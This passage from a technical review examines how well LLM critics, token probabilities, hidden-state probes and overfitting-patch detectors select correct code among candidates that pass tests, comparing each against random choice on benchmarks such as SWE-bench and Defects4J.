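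Ehrlich and colleagues also used the final selection step to choose among five patches per issue, one from CodeMonkeys and four from other leading systems. The step did not filter these patches with tests, but each system had already picked its best patch. Random choice would have solved 60.9 per cent of issues, the model's choices solved 66.2 per cent, and a perfect selector would have solved 80.8 per cent. The model's choices achieved about a quarter of the possible gain over random choice, compared with about half for the original ten patches.

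Trae, a coding tool from ByteDance, requires candidates to pass the project's relevant existing tests. As Gao and Tian (2025), in *Trae Achieves #1 on SWE-bench Verified*, explain, three different models write the patches, and the system removes those that fail these tests. If none pass, it keeps them all. It then makes its choice in two steps:

1. It groups patches whose code is identical apart from comments and formatting. An agent takes a patch from the largest group and checks it against the issue, with the ability to run code. If the agent is satisfied, the system submits the patch.
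2. If the agent is unsure, the system removes duplicates and several agents each vote for one of the remaining patches. If the votes are evenly split, it holds more rounds.

Removing duplicates stops a mistake from gaining weight just because it appears often. The full system solved 70.6 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 60.6 to 62.6 per cent for single attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the three models. The critic chose from patches that had passed tests, but the comparison is with single attempts rather than random choice among the same patches, so it doesn't separate the critic's contribution from the test filter's.

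SELF-POT counted correct choices directly. A judge chose correctly in eight of 13 mixed pools and the earliest-candidate rule in nine, but 13 pools are too few to add much to the results above.

### Larger pools and the critic's largest errors

A system that always submits the critic's highest-scoring candidate will sometimes select a good one and sometimes one that the critic scored far too high. Generating more candidates makes both outcomes more likely.

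Suppose half of a model's candidates are correct. The critic ranks every correct candidate above every wrong one, except for the two per cent of wrong candidates that contain something that earns them the highest score. The critic then picks correctly only if the pool has a correct candidate and none of these high-scoring wrong ones. With n candidates, this happens with probability $0.99^n-0.49^n$.

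| Candidates | Random choice is correct | Critic's choice is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 74% |
| 6 | 50% | 93% |
| 16 | 50% | 85% |
| 32 | 50% | 72% |
| 100 | 50% | 37% |

This critic is right about almost every candidate, yet with 100 of them it is worse than random choice.

As the pool grows, a real critic's accuracy may fall like this or just level off, depending on which candidates get its highest scores. A candidate needs an extreme score to win in a very large pool, so the resampling ceiling applies again. The ceiling is now the share of correct candidates among the top scorers, instead of among those that pass the tests. Accuracy levels off if that share stays the same at higher and higher scores, and falls if wrong candidates increasingly dominate.

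Experiments have found both patterns. Sun and colleagues report that the R2E-Gym classifier stopped improving at about five candidates, while the OpenHands classifier fluctuated after three. Their own predictor kept improving up to eight, but it had access to the reference fix. In the SWE-RM study, Shum and colleagues found that classifiers trained on more than 20,000 examples generally improved as the pool grew to 32 candidates, while some of those trained on fewer than 5,000 got worse. They give the same explanation as above, that a single wrong patch with a very high score is enough to make the classifier choose wrongly.

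All of those pools included candidates that would have failed tests, but an early version of Trae asked OpenAI's o1 model to choose only from patches that had passed the project's tests. Its success rate peaked at five or six candidates, and with eight or nine it was lower than with three or four. Over the same range, the share of problems with at least one correct patch kept rising. Gao and Tian don't identify the cause, and comparing more patches at once may also be harder for a model.

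CodeMonkeys limits this risk by allowing only three patches into the final comparison. The hybrid in R2E-Gym limits it by giving test results more weight than the classifier, so an extreme classifier score can't lift a patch above another that passes more tests.

### Order, wording and other biases

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models as judges on pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong according to the full test suites. It did not first remove answers that failed the visible tests. On 2,103 pairs of contest programs, the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the correct answer 82.0 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

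On the pairs labelled hard, its accuracy was only 62.2 per cent. A pair was labelled hard if many of the leading judges got it wrong, so low scores on these pairs are partly a result of the definition. They show that judges make some of the same mistakes, but not how common such pairs would be among candidates that all pass the tests.

Swapping the order of the two answers changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to favour the second answer, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected. Scoring answers separately removes the order effect but brings back ties. When the model QwQ-32B scored each answer from 1 to 5, it ranked 46 per cent of pairs correctly and 7 per cent wrongly, and tied the other 47 per cent. Breaking those ties at random would have made it right about 69 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 76 per cent when it saw both answers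 together.

Choosing from several candidates is harder than choosing from two. Jiang and colleagues also drew five answers per problem and required the judge to prefer the correct answer to every wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 82 per cent of cases when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written the programs, but in only 42 per cent when it had written them itself. Other judges also did much worse on Gemini's programs, so the gap is probably because a stronger model makes subtler mistakes, not because Gemini favours its own work.

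Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, changed only the wording around the answers that judges compared. They tried 12 kinds of cue, including appeals to authority, remarks about length and irrelevant distractions. Accuracy rose when a cue favoured the correct answer and often fell sharply when it favoured the wrong one. One distraction cut a GPT-based judge's accuracy at recognising correct unit tests from 77.5 to 62.5 per cent. The answer pairs were not limited to candidates that had passed visible tests.

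The researchers added these cues deliberately, and a selection system would normally use neutral wording. But every pairwise comparison still presents one candidate first, and a candidate's comments may contain a claim that the code is complete or thoroughly tested. A simple safeguard against order bias is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts agree. Deleting comments would remove such claims, but most judges in *CodeJudgeBench* were slightly less accurate without comments.

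### Rejecting correct code

Early in 2026, Jin and Chen reported that language models reject a lot of correct code, especially when a prompt also asks them to explain and fix the fault. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study in November with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. The models reviewed short Python and Java programs one at a time.

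With the original scoring, the newer models rejected 20.3 per cent of the programs labelled correct when asked for an explanation and a fix, compared with an average of 60.7 per cent in the original study. Many of those rejections were justified, because one benchmark's released code defined its tests but never ran them, so some programs labelled correct were wrong. After Farrag corrected the labels, the models rejected 5.9 per cent of the correct programs when asked for an explanation and a fix, and 3.7 per cent when asked only for a verdict. They accepted only about 1 per cent of the faulty programs under either prompt.

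Results for other kinds of code are less encouraging. Farrag cites RTLReview-Bench, a 2026 benchmark of hardware designs, on which 12 current models rejected between 2 and 59 per cent of correct modules. Rejecting correct code does less harm when a critic is breaking a tie than when it must approve or refuse each program, because a strict critic can still choose well if it scores wrong candidates even lower. But a critic that answers only yes or no would leave the tie in place if it rejected every candidate.

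These rates cover all the programs, and most of the faulty ones fail ordinary tests. But Farrag also ran every program labelled correct on the strongest public tests for its task and kept only those that passed. The models still rejected some of these, and a search for counterexamples found real defects in 79 programs that had passed the tests. Current critics can therefore find errors that the available tests miss. The models saw one program at a time, so the study doesn't show how often they would choose the correct program from a pool of correct and faulty ones.

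## Do the model's confidence and internal states reveal failure?

As a model writes the candidates, it computes the probability of each token and the internal activity behind those probabilities. A system with access to these numbers can use them to judge the candidates with little extra computation, whereas a critic has to read every candidate again. In one direct comparison, choosing the candidate with the most probable tokens beat random choice in most settings. The evidence that internal activity helps is weaker, because many of the results could come from task difficulty or the length and format of the answer.

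### Likelihood and perplexity

A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. If $p_t$ is the probability of the token it wrote at position $t$, the *likelihood* of a candidate with $T$ tokens is the product of all $T$ probabilities. Each probability is below 1, so long candidates usually have a lower likelihood than short ones.

Choosing by likelihood partly favors short programs. Suppose the model gave each token of program A in the median example a probability of 0.9 and each token of program B 0.85. A has 52 tokens and B has 22, so their likelihoods are $0.9^{52}\approx 0.004$ and $0.85^{22}\approx 0.028$. B's likelihood is almost seven times higher, although each of its tokens was less probable.

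*Perplexity* corrects for length by averaging over the tokens:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\right)$$

Lower perplexity is better, so this rule picks A, which has a perplexity of 1.11, over B, which has 1.18. The probabilities are invented, and a real model might well give B the lower perplexity. Averaging can hide a mistake. If one of A's tokens had a probability of only 0.1, A's perplexity would rise to 1.16, which is still lower than B's.

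Perplexity has the same weakness as voting. If the system samples from the model's unchanged probabilities, a text's likelihood is the share of samples it would make up in the long run. If the model usually treats "median" as the larger middle value, programs like B will be both common and probable.

*On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro and Devanbu, 2025) gives an example from HumanEval in which the task is to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list. CodeLlama 7B gave a higher length-adjusted likelihood to a program that looks at odd positions than to a correct one.

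### Choosing among 100 reconstructed programs

A decompiler reconstructs source code from a compiled program. Mächtle and colleagues drew 100 candidates for each of several hundred C functions, kept those that compiled, and applied every selector to the same pools. The functions came from the benchmarks HumanEval-Decompile, which has short self-contained functions, and ExeBench, which has functions from real projects. The models worked from either assembly code or the rough C-like output of Ghidra, a conventional decompiler.

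| Setting | Random choice | Lowest perplexity | Consensus | Running the code | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Ghidra output | 68.2% | 73.3% | 71.6% | 70.8% | 92.7% |
| HumanEval, assembly | 47.0% | 55.0% | 51.9% | 51.8% | 80.4% |
| ExeBench, Ghidra output | 69.5% | 70.4% | 72.5% | 86.3% | 86.8% |
| ExeBench, assembly | 59.4% | 65.1% | 62.3% | 75.4% | 75.7% |

Choosing by perplexity beat random choice by 5 to 8 percentage points in three settings, which is between a fifth and a third of the possible gain. In the fourth, it gained only 0.9 points, within the variation between runs. Consensus, measured here by textual similarity to the other candidates, did best there among the selectors that don't run code. Mächtle and colleagues suggest that project-specific code makes the model's probabilities less informative. That can't be the whole explanation, because perplexity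 gained 5.7 points on the same benchmark when the input was assembly.

Selecting by running the code did far better on ExeBench, but the selector counted how many of the benchmark's own test assertions each candidate satisfied, and those same assertions decided whether a candidate was correct. A system in use would not have them. It is also unclear why a selector with this information did so much worse than a perfect one on HumanEval. The researchers attribute the gap to the simplicity of HumanEval's functions.

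Compiling is a weak check. A random candidate that compiled was still wrong 30 to 53 per cent of the time. Ordinary tests would have removed many of those errors, and the study doesn't show whether perplexity would still help among the candidates that passed. Decompilation also leaves little room for misreading the request, because the compiled program fixes what the source code must do.

Galanti and colleagues chose the most probable program among those that passed the visible tests, which is a more suitable pool. But they compared the result with CodeT, so the gain may have come from the tests, the probabilities or both.

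### Linear probes

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token, called a *hidden state*. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that predicts some property from these numbers. If h is the hidden state, a common kind of probe estimates the probability that a program is correct as

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. To train the probe, researchers run the model on programs with known test results and adjust w and b until the formula separates the correct programs from the wrong ones. The language model doesn't change. The probe in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) uses one layer and was trained on 512 correct and 512 wrong programs.

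The model's developers did not design any of these numbers to represent correctness. A probe learns whatever separates the two groups in its training data, which may be something other than correctness.

### A direction for correctness

Ribeiro and Devanbu used a method that needs even fewer examples.

1. Take pairs of programs for the same task, one correct and one wrong, and record the hidden state at the end of each.
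2. Subtract one state from the other in each pair, and find the direction along which these differences vary most.
3. Repeat this for every layer, and keep the layer whose direction best separates a second set of pairs.
4. Score a new candidate by how far its hidden state lies along that direction.

In the first experiment, four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had to pick the one correct program out of four. Using the direction, they picked correctly 50 to 56 per cent of the time on BigCodeBench and 41 to 61 per cent on HumanEval, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

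But the correct program was always the benchmark's reference solution, and other language models had written the three wrong ones, so the direction could have done well by recognising model-written code. The two sources differed greatly in likelihood. On BigCodeBench, the models rated the reference solution most probable only about 5 per cent of the time.

The second experiment avoids this problem. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and the direction ranked them without any filtering by tests. The table shows how often the top-ranked program was correct on 121 HumanEval tasks, for directions learned from three sets of examples.

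| Model | Random choice | Likelihood per token | Direction from HumanEval | Direction from MBPP+ | Direction from synthetic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 38.0% | 33.9% | 41.3% | 35.5% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 64.5% | 80.2% | 85.1% | 28.1% | 85.1% |
| CodeLlama | 35.5% | 39.7% | 35.5% | 30.6% | 31.4% |
| OpenCoder | 76.9% | 76.0% | 63.6% | 70.2% | 80.2% |

The results depend heavily on which examples the direction comes from. The direction from synthetic tasks beat random choice for three of the four models, while the one from MBPP+ was worse than random for all four. The largest gain, for Qwen2.5-Coder, may have little practical value, since a single attempt with less random sampling also solved 85.1 per cent.

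On BigCodeBench, all the methods solved less than 9 per cent of the tasks. The direction learned from BigCodeBench itself did slightly worse than random choice for every model.

Ribeiro and Devanbu also asked each model to rate its confidence in its programs, either on a seven-point scale or as true or false. On HumanEval, choosing by these ratings did worse than choosing at random for all four models.

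Finding a direction took 3.75 seconds on average and ranking the candidates for a task took 0.4 seconds, while RankEF, a separate ranking model, took about 172 hours of computing to build. The direction was at least as accurate as RankEF for most models, but only with the best of the three sets of examples, and few of the differences were statistically significant.

### Small seeded faults

If a direction represents correctness, it should still distinguish correct programs from wrong ones when the programs are otherwise identical. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) tested this by making one small change to each correct program, such as replacing `==` with `!=` or deleting a statement, and keeping the altered programs that failed the tests. Each wrong program therefore had the same style and nearly the same text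 as the correct one it came from.

A direction learned from these pairs identified the correct program in 83.3 per cent of new BigCodeBench pairs and 71.6 per cent of new HumanEval pairs, so hidden states do reflect small faults. The researchers then used the same direction to pick the correct program out of four, as in the earlier study.

| Pairs used to find the direction | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
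|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions and independent failed attempts | 56.7% | 52.8% |
| Correct programs and copies with one fault | 19.6% | 47.6% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

On BigCodeBench, a direction that could detect a single fault did worse than random guessing when choosing among independently written programs. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that comparing a program with a damaged copy is a different task from judging separate attempts. The original direction may also have relied on differences in style between reference solutions and model-written code, which the seeded pairs remove. A test in which another model had reworded some of the faulty copies gave almost the same result, 19.0 per cent, so any such difference would have to involve more than names and small edits.

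They also tried 576 combinations of model, benchmark, prompt and method. Averaging the hidden states over the whole program usually worked best on BigCodeBench, while using the last token's hidden state usually worked best on HumanEval. So a system would need labelled examples from its own kind of task to set up such a direction.

Mächtle and colleagues tried the original method on their decompilation pools, where one model had written all the candidates for a task. It scored 0.6 to 2.2 points below random choice across the four settings. Perplexity did better than the original method in every setting.

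### LatentSift: reusing an agent's hidden states

The compute a critic needs matters most for coding agents, whose work logs run to tens of thousands of tokens. Checking 16 candidates per problem from the agent DeepSWE-Preview took about a million tokens, more than generating them. *LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of that computation by saving hidden states while the agent works.

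LatentSift compares each candidate's internal states with those from 1,383 successful and 1,383 failed logs from other projects. A candidate scores well if its states are closer to the successes than to the failures, with later steps weighted more heavily. LatentSift ranks candidates separately on the agent's reasoning, its commands and the commands' output, then takes each candidate's worst rank. It averages that with the candidate's rank from a linear probe and keeps the better half of the candidates. Tests then narrow the pool to about four, and a critic reads only those.

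Han and colleagues compared this with the usual pipeline, in which the critic reads all 16 logs before the tests run. The table shows the results on SWE-bench Verified.

| Agent's model | Solved, critic reads all logs | Solved, LatentSift | Checking tokens per problem, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-Preview | 59.3% | 60.1% | 1,035,000 | 392,000 |
| R2EGym-32B | 46.6% | 47.7% | 600,000 | 305,000 |
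| R2EGym-14B | 43.3% | 43.0% | 575,000 | 291,000 |
| CWM | 54.2% | 54.2% | 930,000 | 467,000 |

LatentSift cut the resources needed for checking by roughly half or more, with little change in accuracy. It didn't always match the best critic. DeepSWE's critic did better with the R2EGym-32B patches, solving 49.7 per cent of tasks.

Most of the saving comes from showing fewer logs to the critic, which any filter that needs little compute would achieve. The researchers tested a filter that kept the eight candidates with the fewest agent steps. With R2EGym-32B it solved 47.6 per cent, practically the same as LatentSift. With DeepSWE-Preview it solved 58.4 per cent, 1.7 points less than LatentSift, so hidden states seem to help with that model.

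Keeping half of a pool is also much easier than choosing one candidate. When at least one of DeepSWE-Preview's 16 patches was correct, LatentSift kept a correct one 97.7 per cent of the time, but discarding half at random kept one 93.2 per cent of the time. The filter runs before the tests, so the experiment provides little evidence about choosing among patches that pass them.

### Difficulty, length and format

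In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) reports AUCs of up to 0.90 for probes on LiveCodeBench. As with critics, a high AUC over many tasks may only mean that the probe detects which tasks are easy.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) describes a probe that read Qwen3-4B's hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and predicted whether its program would pass. The AUC was 0.881 over 444 LiveCodeBench tasks. Removing the linear effect of prompt length lowered it only to 0.842, while length alone gave 0.657. The probe must have used other information about the task, most likely its difficulty.

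Such a signal could help a system decide which tasks to attempt, but it can't help it choose among candidates drawn from the same prompt. Those candidates share the same hidden state at that point, so they all get the same score.

When a probe compares answers to the same question, differences in question difficulty can't affect its choice, but differences in answer length and format still can. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) drew four answers to each of a set of logic questions and used a probe to choose one based on the hidden states of all four. On the 39 test questions with both correct and wrong answers, the probe chose a correct answer 34 times, compared with 23 expected from random choice. But a selector that used only surface features, such as the answer's length and whether it contained a final-answer line, chose correctly 35 times.

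In 34 of the 39 pools, at least one answer had no readable conclusion, usually because the model had run out of tokens. Avoiding those answers guaranteed a correct choice in 26 pools. Kirin then built new pools in which all four answers were readable. On 32 mixed pools, the probe chose correctly 27 times and the surface features 24 times, compared with 20.7 expected by chance. The probe may have a real advantage here, but three questions are too few to tell.

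Kirin also tested whether hidden states reveal a wrong answer before the model states it. A probe read only the first 48 tokens of each answer. In 73 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer to the same question, it scored the correct answer higher 74 per cent of the time. A simple classifier that counted words in the same tokens did so 75 per cent of the time, so the information was already in the text.

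A later check suggests that the probe had learned to detect answers that were about to finish early. In most pairs, the wrong answer reached its conclusion sooner than the correct one. The probe was right in 76 per cent of those pairs, but in only 52 per cent of the others. On school mathematics problems, and with a second version of the model, it did not clearly beat chance.

### What a probe must show in a tied pool

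None of these experiments tested a probe on candidates that had all passed the same tests. A suitable experiment would use pools of such candidates that include both correct and incorrect programs, all written by the same model from the same prompt. Researchers would have to train the probe and choose its layer on other tasks, then measure how often it picks a correct program.

That rate would have to beat random choice, perplexity, and simple rules based on length or number of steps. Otherwise there would be little reason to store hidden states. A fair comparison would also include a model that reads the same text, since a probe that only matches that model uses less compute but gives no new information about errors.

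The experiment would need a lot of data. If random choice is right in half of the mixed pools and a probe is right in 60 per cent, detecting the difference reliably takes about 190 mixed pools. In SELF-POT, only 13 of 465 tied pools were mixed, so at that rate researchers would need roughly 7,000 tied pools. Harder tasks or weaker visible tests would produce mixed pools more often.

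## Do detectors of overfitted patches beat random choice?

Researchers in automated program repair have studied the choice among passing candidates longer than anyone else. Their detectors predict whether a patch that passes the program's tests is correct or overfitting. On realistic sets of patches, most detectors save a reviewer little or no work compared with reading the patches in random order. In the best-known comparison, random selection did at least as well as each detector on 71 to 96 per cent of bugs. The same data suggest that detectors could still meaningfully outperform random choice at the narrower task of picking one patch from a pool of correct and overfitting patches.

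### The first controlled experiment

In 2015, Smith and colleagues measured how well passing patches work on tests that the repair tool was not given. They collected 998 faulty student submissions for six small C homework assignments. Each assignment had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements, and a tool called KLEE generated most of the other from a reference solution, so that the second suite's tests together ran every branch.

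GenProg and a similar tool, TrpAutoRepair, patched the programs using the instructor's tests, and the patches were then graded on the held-out KLEE tests. The median patch from each tool passed 75 per cent of these tests. If a program already passed most of its tests, a patch was more likely to break held-out tests than to fix them.

Patches were better when the tools had more of the instructor's tests, and much worse when the researchers swapped the two suites and used the KLEE tests to guide the repair. The students' own fixes also overfitted, and the difference between students and tools was not statistically significant.

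The researchers also tried voting by running GenProg 20 times on each bug and building a program that returned the patches' most common output. The program did no better than the individual patches, which the researchers attributed to a lack of diversity among the patches.

### Three kinds of detector

*Static* detectors examine the code without running it. One of them, entropy delta, uses a language model to measure how predictable the code is before and after the patch, and favours patches that make it more predictable. This is close to choosing by perplexity. Older static methods instead favour patches that resemble the original code.

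*Dynamic* detectors run the patched program. PATCH-SIM generates new tests and records the path each test takes through the program before and after the patch. It assumes that a correct patch leaves the program's behaviour mostly unchanged on inputs that already worked. In the median example, a repair for even-length lists should barely affect how the program handles [3, 1, 2]. The method can fail when a correct patch reorganises the code and changes many paths.

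*Trained* detectors learn from labelled patches. ComPass, by Zhang and colleagues, works in three steps:

1. It rewrites about 485,000 pieces of code in equivalent forms, for example by renaming variables or turning one kind of loop into another. It then trains BERT, a small language model, to give equivalent versions similar numerical representations.
2. It computes representations of the faulty and the patched code and combines them in several ways, including subtracting one from the other.
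3. It trains a classifier on these combinations to label each patch as correct or overfitting.

### The random baseline

Suppose a tool produces N passing patches for a bug and K of them are correct. A reviewer who reads k patches in random order finds at least one correct patch with probability

$$1-\frac{\binom{N-K}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that all k patches are wrong. If two of six patches are correct, 6 of the 15 possible pairs contain only wrong patches, so a reviewer who reads two patches succeeds with probability 1 − 6/15 = 0.6. Reading four patches raises this to 0.93, and reading five guarantees success. For k = 1, the formula gives K/N, the success rate of random choice.

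Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, used this formula as their main baseline. For each bug, they calculated how many patches a reviewer must read in random order to have an 85 or 95 per cent chance of finding a correct one. In the example above, the numbers are four and five, respectively.

For each bug, a detector's review effort was the number of wrong patches it accepted, plus one. If it accepted one correct and two wrong patches, the effort was three. If it rejected every correct patch, it failed on that bug.

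### Random order against five detectors

Ten older repair tools each ran for up to eight hours per bug on the same type of computer. The bugs came from Defects4J, a collection of real faults in Java projects. The tools produced 819 different passing patches for 92 bugs, and 129 of those patches were correct. A second set contained 170 patches from RepairLLaMA, a repair tool built on a language model, and 63 of them were labelled correct.

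Williams and colleagues selected six detectors but dropped one, MIPI, from the main comparison because it crashed on more than half of the first set. Their headline result is that random selection "outperforms" the detectors in 71 to 96 per cent of cases, where a case is one of the 45 bugs with at least one correct patch. However, these counts include ties.

The published results also include 16 bugs for which every patch was correct. A random reviewer needs to check only one patch for each of these, so a detector can match the random reviewer but not beat it. The last three columns below are a recount of the results for the other 29 bugs, which had both correct and overfitted patches. They compare each detector with the random reviewer's 95 per cent level, and count a failure as more effort.

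| Detector | Kind | Random matched or beat it, all 45 bugs | Less effort than random | Same | More |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy delta | Static | 32 (71%) | 13 | 7 | 9 |
| LLM4PatchCorrect | Trained | 34 (76%) | 11 | 3 | 15 |
| Invalidator | Dynamic | 37 (82%) | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| DL4PatchCorrectness | Trained | 38 (84%) | 7 | 1 | 21 |
| FIXCHECK | Dynamic | 43 (96%) | 2 | 8 | 19 |

On the mixed pools, entropy delta saved effort more often than it added any. The other four did worse than random more often than they did better.

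The measure also slightly underrates detectors. It assumes that a reviewer using a detector reads every wrong patch the detector accepted before reaching a correct one, while a reviewer choosing at random needs only a 95 per cent chance of finding one. A detector that accepted every patch would leave the reviewer with the same choice as before, but it could never score better than random and would often score worse.

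The averages were similar to these results. The random reviewer needed a mean of 9.0 patches per bug at the 95 per cent level. Entropy delta needed 8.5 and Invalidator 8.6, while the other three needed between 10.4 and 11.3. The result changed little when Williams and colleagues used only patches from each tool's first hour.

Invalidator's figures probably overstate how well it would work in practice, because the method relies on the developer's fix (*Invalidator*, 2023), which isn't available while a bug is still open.

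### What the detectors do detect

The second random baseline labels each patch as overfitting with a fixed probability, whatever the patch contains. On the older tools' patches, some detectors gave more accurate labels than this baseline. About 16 per cent of those patches were correct, compared with 40 per cent of the ones LLM4PatchCorrect accepted. The correlation between its labels and the truth was 0.30, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It was also the only detector whose median correlation within a single bug was above zero, so its accuracy did not come only from easy bugs.

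It still did badly on review effort because it rejected too many correct patches. It caught 87 per cent of the wrong patches but accepted only 45 per cent of the correct ones. For 21 of the 45 bugs it accepted no correct patch, and seven of those 21 had only correct patches. Invalidator accepted too many wrong patches, letting through 65 per cent of them along with 92 per cent of the correct ones.

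As with critics, a detector that rejects too many patches does less harm when it is used only to break ties. Suppose a system picks at random from the patches a detector accepts, or from the whole pool if the detector rejects them all. Random choice alone would be right on 30 per cent of the 29 mixed pools. The published table shows how many wrong patches each detector accepted for each bug, but not how many correct ones, so it gives only a range for this rule's accuracy. The rule would be right on 29 to 49 per cent of the pools with LLM4PatchCorrect, and on 30 to 46 per cent with entropy delta. Either detector could therefore be a useful tie-breaker or add nothing.

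Of the 92 bugs, 16 had only correct patches, 29 had both correct and wrong ones, and 47 had only wrong ones. Random choice would fix 27 per cent of the bugs and a perfect selector 49 per cent. That gap of 22 percentage points leaves far more room for improvement than the one or two points in SELF-POT's contest problems.

On the RepairLLaMA patches, no detector's labels correlated with the truth significantly better than guessing, and every detector's median correlation within a bug was zero.

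### Why earlier results looked better

Zhang and colleagues report that ComPass classified 88.35 per cent of 2,274 patches correctly, compared with 82.02 per cent for the best earlier method. Their dataset had 1,105 overfitting patches and 1,169 correct ones, but the correct ones included 965 developer-written patches that the researchers added to balance the two groups. Only 16 per cent of the patches written by repair tools were correct.

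All the overfitting patches came from tools, so a detector could do well by recognising whether a developer or a tool wrote a patch. A rule that labelled every developer's patch correct and every tool's patch overfitting would be right 91 per cent of the time, more often than ComPass. The experiment doesn't show whether ComPass relied on authorship.

The balance of correct and incorrect patches matters too. If ComPass kept the same error rates on a set where 16 per cent of the patches were correct, the share of correct patches among those it accepted would fall from about 89 to 60 per cent. That would still be very useful, so the mixture of authors is the more serious concern.

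Zhang and colleagues also tested ComPass on projects whose patches they had left out of the classifier's training. It still did better than an older trained detector, but its accuracy fell to between 76 and 81 per cent. Its first training step had used other code from these projects, so they were not entirely new to it. Zhang and colleagues did not compare ComPass with random selection, and Williams and colleagues did not test ComPass.

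Other studies built their datasets in similar ways. *APPT* (2023) describes adding simple human bug fixes to make up for a lack of correct patches. *Attention* (2022), by Yang, Wang and colleagues, lists where the patches in earlier studies came from. *Automated Classification of Overfitting Patches with Statically Extracted Code Features* (2019) used 8,299 overfitting patches from repair tools and 2,003 correct patches from developers.

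Many datasets also combine patches from tools that ran for different lengths of time or stopped at their first passing patch. A tool that stops there produces only one patch per bug, so its output can't be used to test how well a detector chooses between alternatives.

Yang and colleagues avoided early stopping by using PraPR, a tool that can try every change it supports. Of its 1,988 passing patches, only 83 were correct. Several earlier conclusions did not hold on these patches. Correct patches no longer resembled the original code more than wrong ones did, and trained detectors tended to do well only on data like their training data. Dynamic detectors mostly still worked, but they did much worse on complicated changes. PraPR's patches are also far from typical, since each changes a single line, but the results show that a detector's score depends heavily on where the patches came from.

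### Comparing selectors when labels are missing

Even in a realistic dataset, someone has to decide which patches are correct, and reviewers often check only some of them. In *Decided or Open?*, Nafis (2026) asks whether the unchecked patches could change the winner of a comparison.

Suppose selectors A and B each choose one patch for each of four bugs. On the first bug, A is right and B is wrong. On the second, they choose the same patch. On the third, B is wrong and A's patch passes the tests but has no review. On the fourth, A is wrong and B's patch is the unreviewed one. Let a and b be 1 if the unreviewed patches from A and B are correct, and 0 if they are wrong. A's lead is then

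$$\frac{1+a-b}{4}$$

A's lead over B can be anything from 0 to 50 percentage points, so the comparison is *open*. If a new test shows that B's unreviewed patch is wrong, A leads by at least 25 points and the comparison is *decided*.

Without the first bug, the lead would be (a − b)/3. More tests could then never prove that either selector is better, because a test can show that a patch is wrong, but passing it doesn't show that the patch is right. At most, testing could establish a tie. Only evidence that a patch is correct, such as a careful review, could put one selector ahead.

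Nafis applied this method to the RepairLLaMA patches that Williams and colleagues had used. Reviewers had stopped checking a bug's remaining patches once they found a correct one, and 79 patches had been marked as overfitting without review. Treating those labels as unknown leaves all ten comparisons between pairs of detectors undecided. But whatever the true labels are, random selection matches or beats each detector on at least 85.7 per cent of the bugs with a correct patch. As before, this includes bugs with only correct patches.

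Nafis also compared ways of choosing among 2,130 Defects4J patches that had passed all the tests. The archived labels were not enough to settle any of the 21 comparisons, even after a round of re-runs. Further tests, reviews and re-runs settled 14, several by a fraction of a point.

A selector that never reads the code beat both APPT, a trained detector, and PrevaRank, which ranks patches by how closely they match features of past fixes. The selector uses only how many model configurations produced a patch and where the patch appeared in their lists. Neither APPT nor PrevaRank clearly beat choosing the patch that the most configurations had produced. However, the selector lost to this simple count on two other sets of patches, which had not first been filtered by tests.

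### Patches by current models

The share of passing patches that are wrong differs between generations of tools. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites rates of 92 to 98 per cent for three early tools and 73 to 81 per cent on two sets of C programs. In Williams and colleagues' data, the rate was 84 per cent for the ten older tools and at most 63 per cent for RepairLLaMA. For the SWE-bench patches discussed in an earlier section, the estimate was 11 per cent. These figures don't measure progress precisely because the bugs and the standards of correctness differ, but a detector built for the early tools' patches would have to work on very different ones in SWE-bench.

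LLM4PatchCorrect accepted 37 per cent of RepairLLaMA's correct patches and rejected 77 per cent of its wrong ones. At those rates, if 11 of 100 patches were wrong, it would reject about 56 correct patches to catch eight or nine wrong ones. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, also warn that extra checks can reduce the number of correct repairs a system delivers. They treat the ratios of wrong to correct patches from classical search tools as specific to those tools.

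The signals may also be weaker on patches from language models. Entropy delta caught 49 per cent of the older tools' wrong patches but only 23 per cent of RepairLLaMA's. Williams and colleagues suggest that code from a language model looks natural even when it is wrong. If so, a detector that mainly flags unnatural code would miss many of a current model's mistakes.

On the other hand, the detectors are old too. LLM4PatchCorrect runs on StarCoder-7B, a small model from 2023, so its failures are weak evidence of what a current model could do as a critic. RepairLLaMA is also small by current standards, and Williams and colleagues tested no patches from coding agents.

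Their method applies to coding agents better than their numbers do. Researchers could test a coding agent's critic the same way if people reviewed every distinct patch that passed the visible tests. Such studies may be slow to appear because, according to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), machine-learning papers and company blog posts seldom mention overfitted patches.

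## When should a system decline to choose?

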